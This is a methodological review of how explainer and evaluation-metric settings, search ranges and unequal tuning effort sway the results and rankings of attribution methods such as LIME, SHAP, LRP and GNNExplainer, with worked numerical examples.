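Most papers report a score averaged over a dataset, but *SAM* found that such averages did not reflect the sensitivity of individual explanations. A new random seed raises the score for some images and lowers it for others. If these changes are independent, averaging over 1,735 images divides the spread by $\sqrt{1{,}735} \approx 42$. LIME's spread of 0.042 in the insertion score would shrink to 0.001, and the seed would seem not to matter, even though a doctor looking at the explanation of one scan is still exposed to the full variation.

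Settings that move most images' scores in the same direction still affect the average. Changing LIME's number of segments moved the average insertion score 130 times as much as changing its seed. In meaningful perturbation, the number of iterations had 74 times the effect of the seed, and the blur radius had 17 times the effect. These ratios are so large partly because averaging removed nearly all of the seed's effect. A study that reports only the spread of dataset averages will therefore underestimate the effect of randomness, so it also needs to report the spread for individual inputs.

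Changing one setting at a time can also miss interactions, like the one Wang and colleagues found between TRAK's regularisation and its number of dimensions.

### When a change is a fault

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) states that explanations should ideally be insensitive to the settings used to generate them. This is right for random seeds and exactness settings, where any change is a calculation error, but much less convincing for question settings, which are supposed to change the answer.

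*SAM* describes an occlusion experiment with a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a blank background. Patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank attributions, because covering a small part of the ball hardly affected the network's output. With a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. Each attribution correctly shows what happens when a patch of that size covers part of the image. *SAM* counts these results as errors, but they are errors only if someone reads them as outlines of the object.

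An explanation method can also be stable because its output depends little on the model. One that always returned the same picture would be completely insensitive to its settings. Guided backprop, a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive signals, has a milder form of this problem. Plain gradient maps for the ordinary and robust ResNet-50 had a similarity of 0.24. Using guided backprop for the ordinary network raised the similarity to the robust network's gradient map to 0.38, although the networks themselves had not changed. Adding samples to SmoothGrad had a similar effect, so smoothing can remove real differences between models along with the noise.

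Measuring an explainer's sensitivity also requires re-running it with nothing changed, to see how much its output varies anyway. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how dividing a numerical feature, age, into bins affects SHAP and LIME attributions, and also re-ran each explainer on unchanged inputs. In several conditions, binning changed LIME's attribution for age no more than a second run did, and re-running LIME changed its ranking of features more than binning did. Without the repeated runs, the researchers could have mistaken this noise for an effect of binning.

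### Changing the score instead of the explainer

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) varied the settings of metrics but not of explainers, so its results are not evidence about explainer settings.

They compared LRP, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP on the image datasets MNIST, FashionMNIST, PneumoniaMNIST and ImageNet. They used a version of the deletion score, so lower is better. For each dataset, they assembled what they call a feasible set of metric settings from common choices in the literature. Each set had 18 combinations, made from three values for the number of pixels removed per step, three fills (normal noise, uniform noise and blur), and the option to normalise the attribution or not.

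Changing only the fill moved LRP from last place to first on MNIST. With uniform noise, the plain gradient scored 20.23, KernelSHAP 23.94 and LRP 25.19, where lower is better. With blur, LRP scored 19.31, the plain gradient 22.96 and KernelSHAP 24.87.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched the feasible set for settings that favoured a chosen explainer over its rivals. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three win:

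| | Settings favouring LRP | Settings favouring the plain gradient | Settings favouring KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | **43.53** | 25.86 | 26.42 |
| Plain gradient | 47.42 | **19.61** | 19.95 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.30 | 19.99 | **19.55** |

KernelSHAP's win is narrow and has no error estimate, so it could be chance. On ImageNet, the plain gradient stayed ahead even after the search, which at best cut KernelSHAP's gap from 3.79 to 0.45.

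The search also improved explainers' scores, for example from 25.20 to 7.86 for LRP on MNIST. This is weaker evidence of manipulation than a change in their ranking, because the scores appear to be sums over the removal steps, and removing 56 pixels at a time instead of 28 halves the number of steps.

Even for a linear model, the choice of fill can change which explanation method scores best. Suppose the output is $x_1 + 3x_2$ and the input is (4, 1). Setting the first feature to zero changes the output by 4, and setting the second to zero changes it by 3, so the first feature should rank higher. But adding the same amount of noise to either feature changes the output in proportion to its weight, 1 or 3, so the second should then rank higher. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general result of this kind for the deletion score. For a linear model, gradient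 times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion are optimal when the fill is zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the fill is added uniform noise.

Wickstrøm and colleagues may have been too optimistic in expecting localisation scores to be harder to manipulate on the grounds that they have one setting or none. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, kept explainers at their Captum defaults and varied how they compared attributions with marked objects. They represented each object as a region, an outline, a box or a point, and scored either the full attribution or only its highest-ranked part. Switching between the full attribution and its highest-ranked part changed which representation matched best for one of the four explainers on two datasets, and for three of the four on a set of chest scans. They also tried ten thresholds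 for what counts as highest-ranked. The threshold hardly affected the pointing game, which uses only the attribution's peak, but it strongly affected a score based on distances between shapes. They advise researchers to report how stable a result is across thresholds. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) also argues against relying on any single threshold.

### The Mean Resilience Rank

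As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the explainers under every combination in the feasible set and averaging the ranks. For explainer $m$, the Mean Resilience Rank is

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{R_m(a)}{M},$$

where $A$ is the feasible set, $M$ is the number of explainers, and $R_m(a)$ is the explainer's rank under settings $a$, from 0 for the lowest score to $M - 1$ for the highest. Because a low faithfulness score is good here, so is a low rank.

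The PneumoniaMNIST table gives a small example with three explainers and three settings. LRP has ranks 0, 2 and 2, so its result is $(0 + 2 + 2)/(3 \times 3) = 0.44$. The plain gradient has ranks 2, 0 and 1, which gives 0.33. KernelSHAP has ranks 1, 1 and 0, which gives 0.22, the best of the three. With three explainers, the worst possible value is 0.67, and the three values add up to 1 unless there are ties.

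Over the whole feasible set and all four datasets, LRP had the best average rank (0.29 ± 0.14), followed by KernelSHAP (0.31 ± 0.31) and the plain gradient (0.41 ± 0.30). The gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is tiny compared with the spreads. If the spreads are standard deviations of the ranks, LRP was first under only about a sixth of the settings and second under about four-fifths, while KernelSHAP was first under nearly half and last under about 40%. In that case, LRP had the better average because it was rarely last.

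Some of the published ranks for single datasets do not fit the formula. On FashionMNIST, LRP's rank of 0.33 with no spread would mean that it came second under every setting, but it came last under one setting in the same feasible set, with 43.80 against 31.83 and 37.36. On PneumoniaMNIST, the three ranks add up to 0.91. These inconsistencies make the reported order of the explainers less reliable than the evidence that the order can change.

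One weakness of the method is the computation it requires. For one MNIST image and one explainer, removing 28 pixels at a time takes 28 runs of the model, while covering the feasible set takes 588. Half of these runs may be unnecessary, because the score depends only on the order of an attribution's pixels, and normalisation that only shifts and rescales the attribution doesn't change that order. Varying explainer settings as well would require new attributions for every configuration. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest a shared database of results to spread the work. A smaller compromise is to use two fills, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does.

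A more serious problem is that somebody has to choose the feasible set. KernelSHAP wins in the example above, but if four settings instead of one ranked the explainers as the first column does, LRP would win with 0.22 against 0.28. Anyone who wanted LRP to win could add a few such settings, each defensible by itself. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set might make manipulation easier. The next section covers how to choose a range.

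The result also depends on which explainers are compared. Suppose X beats Y under two settings and Y beats X under a third. If only these two are compared, X has the better mean rank. If we add two explainers that come last under the first two settings but fall between Y and X under the third, then, counting from 0, X has ranks 0, 0 and 3, and Y has ranks 1, 1 and 0. Y now has the better mean rank, although neither explainer's scores have changed.

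### Mean, worst case and best case

Averaging ranks or scores is one way to summarise a range. Researchers could instead report an explainer's worst result or its best. The choice can decide the winner, as in this invented example with three explainer settings and a score where higher is better:

| Explainer | Scores | Mean | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 | 0.52 | **0.50** | 0.54 |
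| B | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | **0.80** |
| C | 0.35, 0.66, 0.70 | **0.57** | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Using the mean penalises B for settings that a careful user might never choose. Occlusion with a 5-pixel patch is a poor way to find a large object, but that is no reason to mark down occlusion with a suitable patch. The mean may also not match any actual result. In one comparison by Klein and colleagues, integrated gradients ranked first on two robustness scores and between 11th and 13th on the other four, giving a mean rank of 8.3. That example averages over scores instead of settings, but the problem is the same. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) raises the same problem for explanations averaged over many versions of a trained model, questioning whether any single version supports the average explanation.

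The worst-case result is useful to someone who has to run an explainer but cannot check its settings, and who would accept a modest explanation to avoid a very bad one. However, it depends entirely on where the range begins and ends, because including a single absurd value can ruin an explainer's result.

The best-case result is useful to someone who can tune, but only if they can recognise the best setting on their own data. It also tends to improve as more configurations are tried. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports two configurations of SmoothGrad, one labelled for localisation and one for faithfulness, with noise levels of 15% and 10% respectively. The configuration labelled for localisation did marginally better on both pixel-flipping scores, which measure faithfulness, with 6.05 against 6.06 and 5.17 against 5.19 (lower is better). The confidence intervals are many times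 wider than these differences, so it is more informative to show that the two noise levels perform alike than to report which one scored better.

A researcher who has tested the whole range of settings can compute all three summaries from the same runs, so there is little reason to publish only one. Publishing the result for each setting is even better, because readers can then leave out settings they would never use.

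Best-case reporting makes sense only for explainer settings. A user can choose a better patch size and get a better explanation, whereas choosing a kinder fill for the score improves nothing. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, provide a real example. They explained a classifier of breast MRI scans and computed the deletion score with four ways of removing a patch. One of them, attention masking, takes the patch out of the network's calculation instead of painting over it. Lower is better:

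| | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

If the table gave only the best result in each row, random order would beat HiResCAM, because black patches lower the output whatever they cover. It is more sensible to compare methods under the same fill. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout led under all four fills, but their confidence intervals overlapped each time, so the data do not show which is better. Someone who used only black patches would have concluded that even these two were barely better than chance.

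Agreement across a range of settings still does not prove that a result is right. Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 explainers on ImageNet with 11 fills. The deletion rankings changed a lot, while the insertion rankings stayed much the same. But 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the network's usual inputs, so they consider it unreliable despite the stable rankings.

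## Whether search ranges should be the same for every dataset

The result depends on the search range, whether a researcher picks the best setting or averages over many. A researcher studying several datasets can use the same range for all of them or choose a separate range for each.

A single range leaves less room for manipulation. With five datasets and two defensible ranges for each, there are $2^5 = 32$ ways to set up the search, and a researcher could pick one in which a favoured explainer wins. A single range also makes results easier to compare. If LIME does well on one dataset and badly on another, readers know that it did not get a narrower search on the second. *Simple Steps to Success* goes further and fixes StEP's step size at 1 for every experiment, after a rough grid search across datasets and models.

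The case for separate ranges is that the same number can mean different things on different datasets.

### The number of features

LIME's kernel width shows the problem clearly. Suppose LIME makes altered copies of an input by adding independent noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to each of its $p$ features. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a theoretical analysis of LIME, uses this kind of sampling and weights the copies by Euclidean distance. The squared distance between a copy and the input averages $p$, so the typical distance is about $\sqrt{p}$.

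Let the weight of a copy at distance $D$ be $\exp(-D^2/w^2)$, with width $w = 3$. With 10 features, a copy at the typical distance has a weight of $\exp(-10/9)$, or about 0.33. With 100 features, its weight is $\exp(-100/9)$, or about 0.00001.

A weight this small can shrink the explanation's coefficients almost to zero, because LIME by default fits a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Suppose there are 5,000 copies, all at the typical distance, and the penalty is 1. The coefficients are then more than 99% of their unpenalised size with 10 features, but only about 7% with 100. Searching kernel widths from 1 to 5 might therefore be sensible for the dataset with 10 features and useless for the one with 100.

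The researcher can avoid this by fixing the range in units of the typical distance:

| Width ÷ typical distance | Weight at the typical distance | Width with 10 features | Width with 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 6.3 | 20 |

The same rule sets the search ranges for both datasets, but the widths differ because they depend on the number of features. The researcher still cannot adjust the widths to suit a result, which is the main advantage of a single range. This seems the best answer to the dispute wherever such a rule is available.

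LIME's default width for tables, $w = 0.75\sqrt{p}$ for $p$ features, works this way. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that this version of LIME divides each feature into four bins and draws one at random for each copy. The squared distance $D^2$ is the number of features that land in a different bin from the input, which averages $0.75p$. The paper's formula for the weight is $\exp(-D^2/2w^2)$, so a typical copy has a weight of about 0.51 however many features there are.

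Anyone who takes the default width from a paper instead of the code could get a very different value. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, give it as 0.75, *Explaining the Explainer* gives it as $0.75p$, and *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives its square as $0.75\sqrt{p}$. For 100 features, the code uses a width of 7.5, while the papers' versions are 0.75, 75 and 2.7. In Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, those three widths would give the typical copy a weight of practically zero, 0.99 and 0.007.

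Widths that are too small cause problems in practice. Gaudel et al. used a width of 0.1 to explain a random forest trained on wine data, and every attribution was zero. Because of the binning, a copy that differs from the input in even one bin is at a distance of at least 1, and a width of 0.1 gives it almost no weight. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

A relative range keeps the width constant as a multiple of the typical distance, but it doesn't keep constant how much more weight closer copies get. In the example with Gaussian noise, distances become more alike as features are added. If the width equals the typical distance and there are 10 features, a copy one standard deviation below the mean squared distance gets 2.4 times the weight of a copy one standard deviation above it. With 100 features, it gets only 1.3 times the weight, so the fit is less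 local in that sense. To keep this ratio of weights constant, the width would have to grow with the fourth root of the number of features instead of the square root. The researcher has to decide which quantity matters before calling two ranges equivalent.

The rule also does not identify the best multiple. In a simulation with a known structure, *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) found that smaller kernel widths recovered the structure more clearly, but researchers usually cannot make that comparison with real data.

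### Units and distances

Suppose a dataset records age in years and income in euros, and a copy differs from the input by 5 years and 500 euros. The distance is about 500, nearly all of it from income. If the dataset recorded income in thousands of euros instead, the distance would be about 5, nearly all of it from age. No range of kernel widths can correct this, because the units determine which copies are closest to the input.

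Dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation removes the effect of units. *SurvLIMEpy* (2023), a version of LIME for models that predict survival times, does this and also calculates a default bandwidth, which controls how far its altered copies spread. With $n$ examples in the data and $p$ features, the bandwidth is

$$b = \left[\frac{4}{n(p+2)}\right]^{1/(p+4)}.$$

For 1,000 examples, Silverman's rule gives a kernel bandwidth of 0.56 standard deviations with 10 features and 0.91 with 100. A researcher could search from half to twice the calculated value on each dataset.

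Standardising does not help when the data types need different measures of distance. *LIME and Neighborhood* cites a recommendation to use cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images, and warns that choosing a distance for tables that mix numbers and categories can be difficult. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* lists LIME's default for the squared width as 0.25 for images and 25 for text. Comparing these two numbers requires knowing how each version measures and scales distance, so the larger default for text does not mean that text needs a larger neighbourhood.

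### Image size and segment size

An occlusion patch 16 pixels wide covers about 6% of a 64 × 64 image but 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image. If the larger image shows the same scene at a higher resolution, the patch should grow with it, and the researcher can set the search range as a fraction of the image's width. If the larger image shows a wider view with objects of the same size in pixels, the patch should stay the same size. The researcher has to look at the images to tell which case applies, because their dimensions are the same in both.

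In LIME, the number of segments has the same effect as the number of features. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* included larger kernel widths in its search for larger images. Metric settings can also depend on image size, and Wickstrøm and colleagues created a separate set of removal steps for each dataset.

### Graph size and density

GNNExplainer's size penalty adds 0.005 for each edge that the mask keeps, and proportionally less for edges it partly keeps. *CF-GNNExplainer* reports that the part of the graph that affects a node's prediction has 19 edges on average in Tree-Cycles and 1,106 in BA-Shapes, both artificial graphs. If every mask value starts at 0.5, the penalty starts at about 0.05 in Tree-Cycles and 2.8 in BA-Shapes. A prediction with a probability of 0.9 has a log loss of about 0.1, so the penalty would start out smaller than the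 loss in Tree-Cycles and far larger in BA-Shapes.

Dividing the penalty by the number of edges would make the starting points equal, but it would also make the penalty for keeping an irrelevant edge 58 times smaller in BA-Shapes than in Tree-Cycles. The planted pattern has six edges in both graphs, so the undivided penalty is the same for both correct explanations. Dividing makes more sense if larger graphs should have larger explanations.

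### The strength of the output relative to a penalty

An explainer balances a penalty against a term that depends on the model's output, so the penalty's effect depends on the scale of that output. Suppose the explainer uses a lasso penalty that, in the simplest case, shrinks every coefficient by 0.1, stopping at zero. If the explainer fits probabilities, a feature that changes the probability by 0.09 drops out of the explanation. Near a probability of 0.5, the same change is about 0.36 in log-odds, so an explainer that fits log-odds keeps the feature, with a coefficient of about 0.26.

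When the researcher does not know how the sizes of the faithfulness term and the size penalty compare, a range covering several powers of ten is reasonable. Bassan and colleagues kept the weight of the faithfulness term at 1 and searched weights for the size penalty from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-5}$ for their self-explaining network. The researcher could target the range better by measuring both terms on a few inputs first, then choosing weights that make the penalty, for example, between 1% and 100% as large as the faithfulness term.

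### Settings chosen on seven graphs

*CF-GNNExplainer* used the same search grid for all three of its artificial graphs. The same optimiser, learning rate, number of iterations and trade-off worked best on each, but the best momentum was 0 for the two tree-based graphs and 0.9 for BA-Shapes. Momentum carries part of each step into the next, and at 0.9 the steps can grow to ten times their initial size if the gradient keeps pointing the same way. BA-Shapes may have needed larger steps because it is much denser than the other two, with an average of 5.9 edges per node against 2.3 and 2.8. However, it also has four classes instead of two, so density may not be the cause.

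A common range thus allowed different momentum values for different datasets. The paper does not report how many more counterfactuals each value yielded, so it is unclear how many would be missed by using one value for every dataset.

In *RAW-Explainer*, Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah (2025) explained a network that predicts missing links in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. They used four such graphs. Their explainer learns a mask over the existing links and encourages the ones it keeps to form a connected whole. They chose settings by giving the network only the explanation and measuring how highly it ranked the correct entity, averaged over seven explanation sizes. The table shows some of the chosen values. Links per entity is the number of training links divided by the number of entities.

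| | WN18RR | NELL-995 | YAGO3-10 | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training links | 86,835 | 149,678 | 1,079,040 | 272,115 |
| Links per entity | 2.1 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 18.7 |
| RAW-Explainer: size penalty | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| RAW-Explainer: entropy penalty | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| RAW-Explainer: learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.3 |
| GNNExplainer: size penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| GNNExplainer: learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
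| PGExplainer: size penalty | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| PGExplainer: learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

RAW-Explainer uses the same settings on YAGO3-10 and two small graphs, but different ones on FB15k-237. FB15k-237 is the densest of the four graphs, while YAGO3-10 is the largest, with four times as many links as FB15k-237. If a rule for the search range exists, it probably depends more on density than on size.

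But the rule would have to differ between explainers, because on FB15k-237 GNNExplainer and PGExplainer have their highest size penalties while RAW-Explainer has its lowest. For this graph, Kubo and colleagues also switched RAW-Explainer to a different optimiser with a decaying learning rate and gave the network inside it more layers. They therefore chose these settings together, and the size penalty alone may not be comparable across the graphs.

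They list the values they chose, not the ranges they searched, so readers cannot tell whether the ranges were the same. A common range for RAW-Explainer's learning rate would have needed to run from 0.00005 to 0.3, a factor of 6,000. Searching it takes nine values if each is about three times the last. A tenfold range around a good guess takes only three, but such a range for WN18RR would not have included the value chosen for FB15k-237.

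### A grid that decided which genes to report

Where a search range is placed can change a scientific finding even when the usual measure of quality hardly changes. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* shows this with logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue. The setting it examines, $C$, belongs to the model, not the explainer. $C$ controls regularisation, and a low value holds the coefficients closer to zero.

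The study fitted models with 100 values of $C$ on each of 100 splits of the data. It then simulated 50 researchers. Each took ten splits, ran a grid of ten values of $C$, averaged the attributions of all their models and reported the 50 highest-ranked genes. Each researcher did this twice with the same splits, once with the grid centred on 0.01 and once with it centred on 10.

The mean accuracies of the two grids differed by 0.06 percentage points, but the reported genes were quite different. Reports from the low grid included none of 12 genes typical of weakly regularised models, and reports from the high grid never included seven of 12 genes typical of strongly regularised models. One of these seven, HMGCS2, was among the top 50 genes for strongly regularised models in 73 of the 100 splits. The study also drew up shortlists of ten genes for follow-up, leaving out 25 that both kinds of model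 consistently rank highly. On average, the shortlists from the two grids shared only 2.4 genes.

Using the same grid for every dataset would make such reports consistent but not neutral. In the study, clustering the attributions into two groups put the boundary between strongly and weakly regularised models at a $C$ between about 0.04 and about 0.25, depending on the split. A fixed $C$ of 0.1 was on the strongly regularised side in 26 splits and on the weakly regularised side in 74, although all the splits came from the same dataset.

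The result applies most directly to explanations averaged over a grid. LIME attributions depend on the kernel width, so averaging them over a range of widths could give equally arbitrary results. The study held its explainer settings fixed, so it did not test this.

### Two warning signs

A best value at the edge of a search range can be a sign that the range is unsuitable. When several datasets share a range, comparing them helps to identify the cause. In *CF-GNNExplainer*, the best number of iterations and the best trade-off were at the top of their ranges on all three graphs, which suggests that those ranges were too short in general. The best momentum was at the top of its range only on BA-Shapes, which suggests that the range did not suit that graph in particular. (On the other two graphs it was 0, which is a natural limit.) The explainer also did worst on BA-Shapes, where it failed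 to find a counterfactual for 39% of nodes, compared with 21% and 7% on the others.

A study that reports only the setting with the best average across datasets can hide this problem. If the best kernel width is at the bottom of the range on one dataset and at the top on another, the width with the best average may be in the middle. Listing the best value for each dataset reveals the problem.

The other warning sign is a range that changed after the researcher saw the results. Some early trials are hard to avoid, and *BayLIME* (2020), which introduces a Bayesian version of LIME, reports that a few are enough to find a plausible range of kernel widths. Such trials are reasonable if they use separate inputs and the range stays fixed afterwards, but it is much less reasonable to widen the range only where a favoured explainer is losing.

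Widening a range can raise the best score even if the new values are no better than the old ones. Suppose every value is equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of five scores will be too high by about 0.035 on average, and the best of ten by about 0.046. If only one explainer gets the five extra values, it therefore gains an advantage of about 0.01 from noise alone.

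Extending a range is not suspicious if the researcher sets a rule in advance, such as adding values whenever the best one is at an edge, and applies it to every explainer and dataset. If a reason to change the range emerges only later, the researcher can publish the results for both ranges. Bassan and colleagues did this when they narrowed their penalty range to avoid empty explanations.

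## Whether unequal tuning effort decides which method wins

An explainer that gets more tuning tries than competing methods can find better settings and can also score higher by luck. Unequal effort is common. In the PatternLocal experiments, the new method had four tuned settings, while the competing methods had between zero and two. A comparison method left at its default settings may not work properly, as with KernelSHAP at its default of 25 samples.

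### The best of several tries

Suppose two explainers are equally good, and the scores of each one's configurations follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A researcher tries one configuration of the first and 20 of the second, and reports the best score for each.

The best of $n$ independent tries is below a given value only if all $n$ are, so its probability of being below that value is the single-try probability raised to the power $n$. It follows that

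$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + c_n\sigma, \qquad c_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The constant $c_n$ is 0 for one try, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for 20. The expected best scores are therefore 0.60, 0.658 and 0.693.

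The explainer with 20 tries appears to be better by 0.093. It will score higher than a rival with one try about 95% of the time, because the highest of 21 interchangeable scores has a 20 in 21 chance of being one of its 20. Against a rival with five tries, it will still score higher 80% of the time.

Real tuning tries are not independent. Neighbouring points on a grid tend to get similar scores, so 20 of them give less of an advantage than 20 random draws. A good Bayesian search may give more of an advantage than random draws, because it concentrates on promising areas.

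### Better settings and lucky scores

How much of the 0.093 would remain on new inputs depends on why the scores vary. Suppose the configurations' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.04, and measuring each one on a limited sample adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The scores then have the standard deviation of 0.05 used above, since $0.04^2 + 0.03^2 = 0.05^2$. True quality accounts for $0.0016/0.0025 = 64\%$ of the variance, so on average 64% of the winner's lead over the mean comes from true quality and the rest from measurement error.

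| Tries | Expected best score | Expected score of the same configuration on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.658 | 0.637 |
| 20 | 0.693 | 0.660 |
| 100 | 0.725 | 0.680 |

Scoring the methods on new inputs removes the luck but does not make up for unequal tuning. The explainer with 20 tries still leads the one with a single try by 0.06. A user who adopts both configurations will get better explanations from the first, but this is not evidence that the first method is better, because the second would have gained just as much from 20 tries.

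The effect of luck on tuning varies a lot in practice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines searches for the settings of ordinary predictive models and checks for overtuning, where a search moves to a configuration that scores better in validation but worse on test data than one it had already found. Overtuning was almost absent from one collection of searches, but in two others it affected more than half of the runs and was severe in more than 15%.

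Luck affects a ranking less if every method has the same opportunity to benefit from it. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compared models tuned on a validation set with models tuned on the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated results significantly on every benchmark, so it was unfair to compare models tuned in different ways. But when all the models were tuned on the test set, their ranking barely changed. These were predictive models, and explainers with noisier scores could behave differently.

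### What counts as equal effort

Giving every method the same number of tuning tries can be unfair when one method takes much longer per try. Mahlau, Berg and Kayser, in *[Re] On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, repeated experiments with SubgraphX, an explainer that searches for an influential part of a graph. SubgraphX beat GNNExplainer but took about seven times as long. Its most important settings were the numbers of search iterations and samples, and raising them improves performance but increases running time. Even with an equal number of tries, a researcher could keep raising both and give SubgraphX far more computation than GNNExplainer.

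The next example uses that ratio. Explainer X has one setting and takes a minute per try, while explainer Y has four settings and takes seven minutes. Their scores follow the same distribution as before, so neither is better.

| What is equal | Tries for X | Tries for Y | Expected best, X | Expected best, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries (20 each) | 20 | 20 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Computation (140 minutes each) | 140 | 20 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
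| Tries per setting (5 each) | 5 | 20 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

Equal computation favours quick methods, and equal tries per setting favours methods with many settings. A developer could even get extra tries under the second rule by splitting one setting into two. An equal total number of tries favours slow methods and methods with few settings. Twenty tries cover a single setting closely, but with four settings they are barely enough for a grid of two values each, which takes 16. This rule looks neutral in the table only because the calculation ignores how the scores depend on the settings.

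A researcher could instead tune each method until its score stops improving. This suits methods that need a long search, but the result depends on when the researcher stops. Suppose the researcher stops after ten tries without a new best. If tries are independent, there is a 50% chance that none of tries 11 to 20 will beat the best of the first ten, so many searches would end before finding better configurations. The rule also favours explainers with an exactness setting that keeps producing small gains as computation increases. Scores may also stop improving because the search is poor, as in the object-tracking search that never left its starting configuration.

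Even counting tries can be difficult. In Adžemović's experiments, one coordinate search recorded 12 trials but processed 3,950 video scenes, because it tested many candidate values within each trial. TPE processed 2,500 scenes in 100 trials. Adžemović therefore counted scenes instead of trials.

Giving each method the same amount of computation seems the most useful rule for someone choosing an explainer to run on a fixed budget. Someone who wants to know how well a method can perform should care more about whether its tuning search had reached the point where results were barely improving.

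### Seventeen settings for GNNExplainer

*Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data*, the study of tree-shaped records with planted patterns, includes a grid that shows how much a few tries can matter. The table gives the average number of unnecessary parts in GNNExplainer's explanations for different values of its two penalties:

| | Size penalty 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
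|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty 0.01 | 9.14 | 7.30 | 5.30 | 4.79 | 5.89 | 7.16 |
| Entropy penalty 0.1 | 6.52 | 4.18 | 15.31 | 15.61 | 13.85 | 12.23 |
| Entropy penalty 1 | 36.77 | 22.97 | 6.40 | 4.07 | 29.71 | Not reported |

The worst result, 36.77, came with a size penalty of 0.005, the value that Ying and colleagues published for GNNExplainer. The best result, 4.07, came with the same entropy penalty but a size penalty 20 times larger. Each figure is an average over 420 generated datasets with a standard error below 1, so noise explains very little of the difference.

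These figures allow the best-of-$n$ calculation to be repeated without assuming a normal distribution. A configuration drawn at random from the 17 averages 12.2 unnecessary parts. The best of five random draws averages 4.9, and the best of all 17 is 4.07. Going from one try to five therefore removes 7.3 unnecessary parts on average, and going from five to 17 removes only another 0.8. A rival method with five tries would have been at little disadvantage against one with 17, but a rival with one try could have looked uncompetitive.

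Only three of the 17 configurations did worse than a random ordering of the parts, which averaged 22.04 (lower is better). None beat plain gradients, which have no settings to tune and averaged 1.63, less than half the score of the best configuration in the grid.

The paper's main results give a tuned average of 2.39, which is hard to reconcile with its breakdown by type of planted pattern. Five of the seven types have tuned averages between 3.54 and 5.37, too high for that overall average. Plain gradients did better on all five types and also have the lower overall average, so they lead whichever figure is right.

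### Tuning the wrong settings

A paper can report a grid search for every comparison method and still leave out the settings that matter. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Self-Interpretable Graph-Level Anomaly Detection*, introduced SIGNET, a network that detects unusual graphs and marks the part that makes each one unusual. They compared SIGNET's explanations with those of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, each applied to three existing detectors.

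For SIGNET, they searched seven settings, including the learning rate, the number of training epochs and the size of the part that extracts explanations. A full grid over the listed values would have 10,752 configurations, but they needed fewer because they searched the settings in groups. For the two post-hoc explainers, they list only the number of training iterations and the learning rate. They do not mention searching GNNExplainer's size and entropy penalties, the two settings that changed its results from 4 to 37 unnecessary parts on the tree-shaped records.

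Liu and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the edges of the known explanation above other edges, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Over six datasets, SIGNET averaged 78, while GNNExplainer, applied to three detectors, averaged 51. PGExplainer did better than GNNExplainer, and in its best case it scored 83 against SIGNET's 79. Liu and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explainers do not suit every anomaly detector. They may be right, but a result near chance is weak evidence against GNNExplainer if its penalties stayed fixed, because the wrong penalties made it worse than chance on the tree-shaped records.

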